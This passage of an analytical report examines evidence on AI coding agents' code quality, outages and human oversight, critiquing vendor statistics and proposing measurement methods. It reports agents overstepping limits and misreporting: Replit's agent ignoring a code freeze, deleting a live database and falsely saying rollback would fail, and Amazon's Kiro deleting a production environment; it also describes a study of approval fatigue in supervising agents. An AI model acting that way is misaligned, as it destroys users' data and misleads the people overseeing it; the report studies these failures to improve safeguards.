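All five figures are correct. An organization that wants to know whether its customers are safer needs the first figure, and should also separate minor failures from serious ones. The rate per change helps decide how much testing the next change needs. The rate per line is the easiest to improve artificially, because an agent that writes longer code for the same feature lowers it without preventing any failures.

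### Churn and duplication

GitClear's reports did much to make churn a common worry about AI-written code. The first, GitClear (2024), covered 153 million changed lines and found that churn within two weeks rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. These figures are now dated, and they were weak evidence about AI even then, because they compared years rather than AI code with human code, and the earliest years predate Copilot's general release. GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) extended the data to 2024 and found more duplicated blocks, more churn and fewer moved lines. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse because developers often move code so that several parts of a program can share it.

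The newest edition, by GitClear and GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose 81%, moved code fell 70%, and updates to code untouched for over a year fell 74%. Code that suppresses errors without fixing their cause rose 47%. This increase could distort any measure based on tickets, because a program that suppresses errors may generate fewer bug reports while working no better.

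AI-assisted commits were only a quarter of the total. If duplication in human commits had not changed and all commits were the same length, AI-assisted commits would have needed more than four times as much duplication as human ones to produce an 81% rise. They may be that repetitive, but GitClear may also have missed some AI use, or developers may have changed how they work for other reasons. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, said it was encouraging that duplication had not increased as much lately and that churn had risen only somewhat.

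In a January 2026 study, GitClear measured individual developers' AI use through direct connections to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background*, heavy users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code could therefore have been from 10% lower to 125% higher than non-users'. GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells code analytics and offers to produce the same figures for readers' own teams.

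Faros, which also sells engineering analytics, reports a far larger rise in churn, of 861%. But Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter, whatever the age of the deleted lines. The two definitions can rank teams in opposite orders:

| | Deleted ÷ added | Share of new lines deleted within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Team replaces 10,000 old lines with 2,000 better ones | 5.0 | 0% |
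| Team adds 2,000 lines and deletes 1,000 of them a week later | 0.5 | 50% |

Faros's measure gives the team that cleaned up old code ten times as much churn as the team that threw away half its new work. Faros acknowledges that the rise in churn it found could reflect wasted work or overdue refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. GitClear found that developers are updating less old code, which makes refactoring a less likely explanation, though the two companies studied different firms.

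### Bugs and incidents per pull request

Faros collected two years of records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters of lowest AI adoption with the two quarters of highest adoption:

| Measure | Change from low to high adoption |
|---|---|
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
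| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Teams mostly adopted AI over time, so the quarters with high AI use are probably also the later ones, and Faros would credit AI with the effects of a growing customer base or better incident recording. Faros also reported only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't see which ones had no such correlation. It notes that AI reviewers, which now review a quarter of pull requests, may have inflated the number of comments.

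If bugs rose 54% per developer and 28.7% per pull request, each developer must have merged about 20% more pull requests, close to the 16% that Faros reports. The incident figures are inconsistent with this increase, because incidents could rise 57.9% per month and 242.7% per pull request only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half. The two incident figures probably cover different teams, or average each team's percentage change, which lets a team that went from one incident to ten dominate the result. The tripling of incidents per pull request is therefore a poor headline figure. The rise in monthly incidents is more believable and closer to what customers experience.

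The size of pull requests also grew by 51%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros plans to examine in a future edition whether size explains the deterioration. Its previous report found a 9% rise in bugs per developer. Faros calls the jump to 54% a "concerning acceleration" but warns that the two datasets differ too much to establish a precise trend.

Size also matters in CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the other group's 6.45. Logic errors were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

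If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long, the two groups would have had the same number of issues per line. A gap of that size is plausible, since *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that the median AI-written change in Google's code had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human changes. CodeRabbit also counted faults in submitted code, some of which reviewers would have caught before release. CodeRabbit sells AI code review and recommends it in the report as a remedy.

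### What happens to agents' pull requests

Academic studies mostly use public projects and have less commercial interest in the results, but their findings also conflict. Merge rates are the simplest measure. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that projects merged 83% of Codex's and 43% of Copilot's. Projects also merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements, so an agent can have a high merge rate because people give it easier work.

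Projects reject pull requests for many reasons besides faults. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections and could attribute only 36% to a visible failure by the agent. Another 31% had unrelated causes, and the rest had no clear explanation.

Merge rates also depend on who can merge their own work. In five projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged 41% of agent pull requests and 80% of human ones. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were almost identical, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Without such approval, 61% of human pull requests were still merged, usually by their own authors, compared with 12% of agent ones. Agents also received approval less often, so merge permissions explain only part of the gap.

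#### Fixes and reverts after the merge

Studies that track code after it is merged come closer to measuring defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 pull requests, based on 74 fixes to agent work and 95 to human work.

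*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Developers and agents replaced agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones (1.11 times, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but replaced them to fix bugs 1.51 times as often (interval 1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, bug fixes had replaced 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. A firm that tracked only the overall replacement rate would have missed this difference. Reverts were too rare to show whether agent-written code was reverted more or less often, with an interval from 43% fewer to 254% more.

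At Google, Tran and colleagues found that people reverted AI-written C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones, although the AI changes broke the build about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers also raised 1.92 times as many objections to AI changes that had to be resolved before merging. These comparisons don't adjust for AI changes being longer. The lower revert rate may mean Google's tests and reviewers catch the worst faults. AI changes also contained a larger share of new code, and new code that little else depends on is probably less likely to need an urgent rollback.

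#### How method decides the answer

Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of an analysis comparing how long agent and human code lasts, using 854,139 lines, to test how much researchers' choices affect the result. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than random relabelling would produce.

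They also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. In earlier work by the same group, automatic classification using the keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. This error doubled the apparent difference in maintenance between agent and human code.

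An analysis of deletions can overstate how long lines of code last. If a developer rewrites a line in its second year, nobody can delete the original after that. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) explains that an analysis following the project for ten years may still count the line as surviving for the other eight. Code that people constantly rewrite would then look unusually durable.

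Together, the studies moderately support the view that agents' code needed more bug fixes in open-source projects in 2025 and early 2026. They don't support the stronger claim that this code is disposable. Most of the agents studied are also several generations old.

### Which kinds of fault

Total counts ignore how faults differ, so researchers sort them into types. A review of 114 studies by He and nine co-authors (2026) uses nine dimensions of quality. SYSUSELab's *Taxonomy of Quality Issues* lists correctness, security, robustness, maintainability and compliance among them. Compliance covers problems such as copyright infringement and leaks of private data. Few issues across these dimensions would appear in a count of reverts.

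Tran and colleagues sorted the warnings from Google's code-checking tools in a similar way. Per line of code, AI-written C++ had 23% more warnings about efficiency and 8% more about maintainability, but 6% fewer about correctness and safety. Two narrow categories, including unnecessary copying of data, accounted for 82% of the excess. A firm can use such a taxonomy to target common faults. When the researchers gave a model feedback on specific efficiency problems, the warnings in its code fell by 11% in a test on 50 functions.

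The efficiency problems may also have increased memory use, which grew over the year by 36% for functions written mostly by AI and by 25% for those written mostly by people. People are unlikely to file a bug report when a program gives the right answer but uses too much memory.

### Attributing defects to AI

Comparing AI and human code requires knowing which is which, and repositories often don't record it. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) examines two projects whose developers use AI heavily. Bot accounts had opened only 32 of about 33,000 merged pull requests, so Li and colleagues concluded that people drove the projects' rapid growth. But a developer can submit an agent's work from a personal account, and the paper acknowledges that repository records don't show AI authorship.

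Labels can credit human work to AI and AI work to humans. When Rahman's group checked 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents, 67% were the agent's work, 22% were mixed and 6% were human. Hidden AI use in the "human" group makes the two groups look more alike. If AI changes fail 6% of the time and human changes 4%, but half of the changes labeled human are AI's, the measured human rate is 5% and the gap falls from two percentage points to one.

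Disclosing AI use may also affect how reviewers treat the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests within the same projects. The merge rate was 8.4 percentage points lower for pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement than for human ones, but only 2.1 points lower when the agent's involvement was undisclosed. Reviewers may be stricter with labelled AI work, or people may be more likely to disclose AI use on some kinds of task than on others.

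#### Different tasks, and little human code left

Google avoids much of the labelling problem by recording whether a person or an AI produced each piece of text as developers work. Even perfect records don't make the comparison fair, though, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. Suppose AI and people are equally reliable, and both fail on 2% of easy changes and 10% of hard ones:

| Author | Easy changes | Hard changes | Failures | Failure rate |
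|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 | 100 | 26 | 2.9% |
| People | 50 | 50 | 6 | 6.0% |

People appear twice as error-prone only because they kept more of the hard work. If they then give 40 of their 50 easy changes to AI, their failure rate rises to 8.7%, even though they are no less careful. The bias would be reversed at a firm that gave AI its hardest problems.

The group of human-written changes also becomes too small to give a precise failure rate. With 6 failures in 100 changes, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 13%, which is too wide to reveal most differences that matter to a firm. At Google, AI's share of code across major languages rose from 29% to 69% during the study, so the remaining human code was probably not typical of what people had written a year earlier.

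A firm can reduce the bias by grading each task's risk before anyone decides whether AI will do it, then comparing tasks of the same grade. Once AI does almost all the work in a grade, the firm can instead have teams adopt AI at different times and compare their services' monthly failures. This measures the effect of adopting AI rather than the quality of AI-written code, so it would also include faults in human-written code that reviewers missed because they were busy with agents' pull requests. In a comparison by author, those faults would count against people.

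## Outages and other incidents

Incidents are the most direct evidence on safety because they are failures of running systems people depend on. But people often disagree about whether AI caused them. The best-documented cases come from Amazon and Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

For 13 hours in mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one region could not use Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes to the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro determined that the best option was to "delete and recreate the environment".

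AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers didn't need it. AWS employees also said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. AWS then trained its staff and required peer review for access to production.

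Amazon accepts that the outage happened but disputes the cause. In a public reply, it blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The employees' account could also be true, since the agent could have chosen a destructive action that the permissions allowed. Amazon's explanation is useful for prevention, because tighter permissions would stop a careless person as well as an agent. But it doesn't settle whether using AI made the outage more likely, which depends on whether an engineer working without the agent would also have deleted the environment.

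Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that claim, Amazon would need to publish failure rates for similar operations with and without AI.

By Amazon's account, the outage did little damage, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many customers' apps and websites offline, so outages of similar length can differ greatly in harm.

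### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see account information or product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Staff had prepared the document for a meeting, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting took place. The Financial Times saw both versions.

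Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Evidently nobody checked the advice against current information in time. Amazon also said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than they should have, so they also lacked a limit on the damage.

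Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to documents that Roytburg cites. Press reports also described a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026).

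Staff may have deleted the reference because it was accurate but embarrassing to the company, or because it was a mistake in the draft. In its reply, Amazon called the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI" but also described an engineer who acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. If the engineer could have spotted the problem by quickly checking the wiki's date, this was over-reliance. A comparison of AI-written and human-written code would miss the over-reliance, or even count the incident against people.

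### The database deletion at Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. SaaStr and Fortune (2025) give broadly the same account of what went wrong:

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent kept making changes. Lemkin gave it eleven warnings in capital letters.
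2. The agent queried the database and got empty results.
3. It ran destructive commands on the live database, deleting 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles.
4. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.
5. Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

The most important missing safeguard was a separate database for development. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The freeze was also only an instruction to the agent, and no technical control enforced it.

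Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now gives published apps their own production database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't truly enforce a freeze.

Nobody seriously disputes the deletion, but its cause is less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. That explanation is generated text and may not reflect the real cause, and the agent had already given false information about rollback. SaaStr describes that false information as deception, but it also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without intent. A log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation.

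Customers of other suppliers were still at risk of similar failures. An agent in Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

### Surveys of outages

Several companies have surveyed how common such failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had had a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. This figure is the source of the October 2026 claim that four in five organizations had suffered outages from AI code.

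InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The 300 respondents, surveyed in July and August 2026, were senior leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. These companies have more code that could break than most, so the 81% doesn't describe organizations in general.

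Other surveys used different wording. CIO Influence's *Harness Report Reveals AI Velocity Paradox* (2025) covers an earlier survey by Harness, which sells tools for releasing software. Qodo asked about both incidents and complete outages in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026).

| Sponsor and date | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
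| Harness, 2025 | 900 engineers and managers | Production incidents caused by AI-generated code | Nearly 75% |
| Qodo, March 2026 | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Qodo, March 2026 | The same 500 | A complete outage directly caused by AI-generated code | About 25% |
| Undo, July–August 2026 | 300 senior engineering leaders | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months | 81% |

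Qodo's figure falls from 89% for any AI-related incident to about 25% for a complete outage. Undo's 81% combines incidents and outages, so the share with an outage could be far lower. The difference between "linked to" and "caused by" also matters. After its retail outages, Amazon could truthfully have reported an incident linked to AI tools and denied that AI-written code had caused any incident.

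#### Why a share of organizations is not an incident rate

An organization with one minor incident counts the same in these surveys as one with fifty serious outages. The surveys also don't take into account how many changes each organization made. Suppose that all organizations are alike and that every AI-assisted change has the same small chance of causing an incident. The share with at least one incident is then

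1 − (1 − chance per change)^(number of changes).

Very different levels of risk can produce a share of 81%:

| AI-assisted changes in six months | Chance per change that gives 81% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 61 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 603 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,022 |

If every organization then doubled its number of AI-assisted changes, the share would rise from 81% to 96%, even though each change was as safe as before. If the changes also became half as risky, the share would stay at about 81%. A trend in these surveys could therefore come from wider AI use, riskier code or both.

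The surveys also don't compare AI-written code with human-written code. Large companies had outages long before AI, and most might report an incident linked to human-written code in any six-month period.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) found that 78% of respondents report more incidents once AI-generated code ships. Its headline, "78% more incidents", wrongly presents that share of respondents as the size of the increase. If each of them had gone from 100 incidents to 101, the share would still be 78%, but the increase would be 1%.

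Harness' *The AI Multiplier Effect* comes closer to a rate because it takes the number of deployments into account. Very frequent users of AI coding tools said that 22% of deployments led to a rollback, an urgent fix or an incident that affected customers, compared with 20% for frequent users and 15% for occasional ones. But these figures are respondents' estimates, and very frequent users also deployed more often, so they may work on different kinds of software. All four sponsors sell products that such problems make more attractive.

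#### What Undo found about debugging

Leaders in Undo's survey estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. There is no matching figure from before AI, so these estimates don't show that AI increased debugging. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, which would be hard for a senior leader to know.

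Also, 93% said an AI hallucination (invented information) had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. As with the other shares, this could mean one wrong diagnosis or hundreds. But AI can also make an incident worse during the repair, even if people wrote the faulty code. An organization could check for this by recording whether responders used AI and how long they pursued a wrong explanation.

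### Why incident counts arrive late

An organization can avoid the surveys' problems by counting its own incidents per change, but it may have to wait years for a clear answer. Suppose it compares a period before it adopted agents with an equally long period afterwards. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a 5% significance level). If *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of changes it needs in each period is about

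(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Rise to detect | Changes needed in each period | Wait at 1,000 changes a month | Wait at 100 changes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate from 5% to 7% | 2,200 | About 2 months | Almost 2 years |
| Serious incidents from 1 to 2 per 1,000 changes | 23,500 | About 2 years | Almost 20 years |

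The second rise is proportionally much larger, since serious incidents double, but it takes more than ten times as many changes to detect because serious incidents are so rare. Among 23,500 changes, the organization would expect about 24 serious incidents at the old rate and 47 at the new one, so its customers would have suffered more than 20 extra by the time the evidence was clear.

The tools would probably have changed so much in the meantime that a two-year average described no particular way of working.

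Older records can shorten the wait. An organization with enough of them to know its old rate almost exactly needs about 9,900 new changes to detect the doubling, or ten months at 1,000 a month. But the older the records, the less comparable they are, because the software, customers and staff have also changed.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent. In practice, one weak component can cause several incidents in a week, and such a cluster provides less information than the same number of unrelated incidents. The wait could therefore be even longer.

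If a small organization makes 100 changes a month and its rate of serious incidents doubles to 2 per 1,000 changes, it still has a 55% chance of having none in a quarter.

Incident counts can reveal a large increase sooner than a small one. If an organization makes 1,000 changes a month, a rise from 1 to 10 serious incidents per 1,000 changes would probably be clear within a month or two. Organizations can also fix a problem that a single incident exposes without waiting for statistics. Replit had good reason to separate its databases after one deletion, whatever the average rate of incidents was.

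### Under-reporting and changing definitions

The long wait is worthwhile only if people record incidents consistently. The public record is especially incomplete. The Cost Explorer outage became widely known about two months later, because employees talked to a newspaper. Its entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, links to press reports and Amazon's reply. An identical outage at a company whose employees stayed silent would probably be missing from the database.

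*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases are useful examples of what can go wrong, but nobody knows how many others went unreported or how many tasks agents completed safely, so the count can't be converted into a risk per task.

Under-reporting also happens inside organizations. Engineers may repair a fault without opening a ticket, or leave out the AI's role because they don't want to lose access to the tool. Incident forms may have no field for AI involvement. If an organization adds one, its recorded AI-related incidents will rise from zero even if safety hasn't changed.

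The definition of an AI-related incident matters just as much:

| Counting rule | Cost Explorer outage | Retail incident with the outdated wiki | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was using an AI tool | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An agent took the damaging action | Counts, by employees' account | Doesn't count | Counts |
| AI-written code contained the fault | No sign that it counts | Doesn't count, according to Amazon | Doesn't count |

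The narrowest rule could therefore exclude all three incidents that involved AI. The change failure rate would also exclude the Replit deletion, because the agent ran commands directly on the database and didn't deploy anything.

The total can also depend on which part of an organization is counted. AWS employees told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving an earlier AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A count for AWS would leave it out, but a count for the whole company might include it.

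An organization can reduce these problems by recording facts before anyone assigns blame. For each incident, it can note what the AI did, which permissions the AI had, who approved the action, what failed and how many customers were affected. If it later changes its definition of an AI incident, it can use these facts to reclassify old incidents. Someone outside the team involved should classify the incidents, and the organization should keep earlier versions of the record. With such records, Amazon could have shown whether it removed "GenAI-assisted changes" because the evidence was wrong.

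### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, thanks to a safeguard or luck. For example, a permission check might block an agent's command to delete live data, or an engineer might notice just in time that an AI tool's instructions are for an old system. Any changes that Replit's agent made during the freeze, before it deleted the database, were near misses too. They showed that the freeze wasn't working while there was still time to cut off the agent's access.

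Near misses are useful because they are more frequent than serious incidents. Suppose an organization has 20 near misses for every serious incident, and both double. Near misses go from 20 to 40 per 1,000 changes, which takes about 1,140 changes in each period to detect. At 1,000 changes a month, the organization would detect the increase in just over a month, instead of the two years it would take using serious incidents.

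Near misses indicate the risk of serious incidents only if the two rise together. An agent might trigger hundreds of blocked commands while trying to read files it doesn't need, but that count would be a poor measure of the risk of losing data. An organization should therefore check which kinds of near miss have causes similar to those of its actual incidents, and track those separately. It should also examine harmless incidents as carefully as harmful ones. Amazon says it does this through its Correction of Error process, which reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers.

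The main drawback of counting reported near misses is that a rise may only mean better reporting. Suppose 100 near misses occur in one quarter and staff report 20% of them. The next quarter, 80 occur, but staff report half of them after a campaign to encourage reporting. Reports double from 20 to 40, even though near misses fell by a fifth.

Automatic logs of blocked commands and cancelled deployments avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But the number of blocked commands also rises when agents do more work or the organization adds stricter rules. The organization should therefore record those changes alongside the count, and track near misses per agent task as well as in total.

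Drills can help estimate the number of near misses that only people notice, including those that go unreported. A security team could stage 20 near misses on a copy of the system, without telling staff which events are staged, and count how many they report. If staff report 10, the reporting rate is about 50%, and 40 genuine reports would suggest about 80 near misses. With 20 drills the estimate is rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 55 to 150. Even so, repeated drills would reveal a large change in the reporting rate.

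Rewarding teams for having few near misses on record would undermine reporting, since the easiest way to lower the count is to stop reporting them. A team that uses agents heavily and reports no near misses for a year deserves a closer look. Each report should also include how the problem was found, because a fault caught by a reviewer calls for a different response than one found by chance an hour before release.

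## Early signs of unsafe reliance

An organization can count incidents and near misses only after something has gone wrong. For an earlier warning, it has to find out whether its people would catch the AI's mistakes. The most direct way is to deliberately show them mistakes and count how many they catch. Ordinary records, such as how quickly reviewers approve changes, are easier to collect, but researchers have compared few of them with later defects or incidents.

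### Experiments with wrong AI output

#### Approving dangerous commands

The largest recent experiment tested people supervising a coding agent. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

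Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the later group may also have included more careless testers, since people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the testers doing poorly. The testers may also have been less careful because they weren't protecting their own code. Even so, engineers doing real work would have to catch such commands almost four times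 as often as the testers did to stop half of them.

#### Reviewing code

In a 2026 experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or to AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

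*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, and the researchers randomly described two of the four authors as having used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but disclosure of AI use did not.

In the survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. These self-reports differ from the results of the experiments, but both could be right, because judging a whole pull request is a bigger job than judging one revision. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that labelling AI-written code will make reviewers catch more of its errors.

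Giving reviewers an AI assistant may do little to help them find the worst errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

#### Answering questions and writing

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured reliance on right and wrong output separately. Participants who saw an AI model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. The questions the model got wrong were probably harder for people too, so a reasonable check wouldn't have caught every wrong suggestion they adopted. When participants rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

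*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found much less over-reliance among teams answering questions with AI help. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up because of the AI's input only 1.7% of the time. This figure covers only people who had already worked out the answer, which reviewers have rarely done when they open an agent's finished code. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%. Something similar could happen if an AI reviewer approves an agent's code before a person reads it.

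The way people check AI work can also affect how much they over-rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants used AI for writing projects, and the researchers put errors in the AI's work on three of them. Over-reliance differed significantly between groups that saw different prompts meant to make them think harder. It was lowest with a prompt about assumptions and highest with a "what if" prompt. The difference was modest, but a firm can't assume that every extra checking step will work equally well.

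### Seeded errors at work

A firm can run the same kind of test on its own reviewers:

1. Someone outside the team chooses a random sample of changes that are due for review.
2. That person adds one known error to each, based on mistakes the AI has actually made.
3. Reviewers check the changes in the usual way, without knowing which ones contain a planted error.
4. The coordinator records whether they caught it and tells them immediately after their decision.

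If reviewers catch 24 of 30 errors planted to test them, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. They may be missing between about 8% and 39% of errors. Even if they caught 80 of 100, the interval would still run from about 71% to 87%.

Changes in the catch rate also take a long time to detect. A firm needs about 80 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, and about 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%. A team that sees five seeded errors a month would need 16 months to collect 80, so pooling the results of several teams makes sense.

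The test also needs to include some code changes without planted errors. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the firm should also record how often reviewers object to correct code.

#### Choosing the errors

A catch rate depends heavily on which errors the coordinator plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code with planted bugs, and their detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. They could spot a tax calculation that used one flat rate, because the arithmetic looked wrong. But when a function estimated interest rates with the wrong formula, the reviewers criticized something else and declared the code correct in all five reviews. Nothing in the code revealed the mistake, so a person who didn't know the conventional formula might have missed it too.

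Suppose a firm's reviewers catch all loop-boundary errors, 90% of unsafe permissions and half of business-rule errors. On a test with ten of each, they catch 24 of 30. If the next test has 16 loop-boundary errors, 10 unsafe permissions and 4 business-rule errors, they catch 27 of 30. The catch rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the reviewers are no better at catching any type of error. The firm should therefore keep the mix of errors constant and report each type separately.

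If the seeded errors are a realistic mix, the catch rate can also help estimate how many real errors get past review. If reviewers found 48 real errors in a quarter and catch 80% of seeded ones, there were probably about 60 real errors, of which reviewers missed 12. The interval of 61% to 92% for the catch rate gives a range of roughly 4 to 31 missed errors. This estimate will be too low if real errors are subtler than seeded ones.

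#### Costs and risks

The worst outcome would be a planted error reaching customers. Anthropic avoided this by changing only what testers saw, not what the computer would run. A firm could show reviewers an altered copy of a change and keep the original separate. Someone would still have to review the original, because the first reviewer saw only the altered copy.

If a firm plants errors in real branches of the code instead, it needs an automatic rule that stops those changes from merging. The coordinator should keep the list of planted errors outside the codebase, where reviewers and agents can't find it. Agents shouldn't work from those branches, since they can copy existing faults into new code.

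Reviewers will learn to expect planted errors. This may make them more careful, which is good for safety but raises the catch rate above what it would be without the tests. They may also learn to recognize the coordinator's style, or get used to seeing more mistakes than the AI normally makes. A firm can limit these problems by announcing the programme but not the dates, keeping planted errors rare and changing who writes them.

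The tests also take time. If each planted error takes an hour to write and half an hour to review and discuss, 30 errors take 45 hours. Reviewers may also resent being tricked, particularly if their managers see individual scores. A firm should report results by team and keep them out of performance reviews, or people will look for planted errors and neglect real ones.

### Signs in review records

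Review records cost almost nothing to collect, but each sign of careless checking in them also has innocent explanations.

Review time per changed line should fall when reviewers start skimming. But it also falls when changes contain renamed files or automatically generated code, when the reviewer knows that part of the system well, or when the same feature takes more lines of code. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on a feature that used to take 100 lines and now takes 150, their time per line falls from 18 seconds to 12. Recorded review times can also include time spent waiting.

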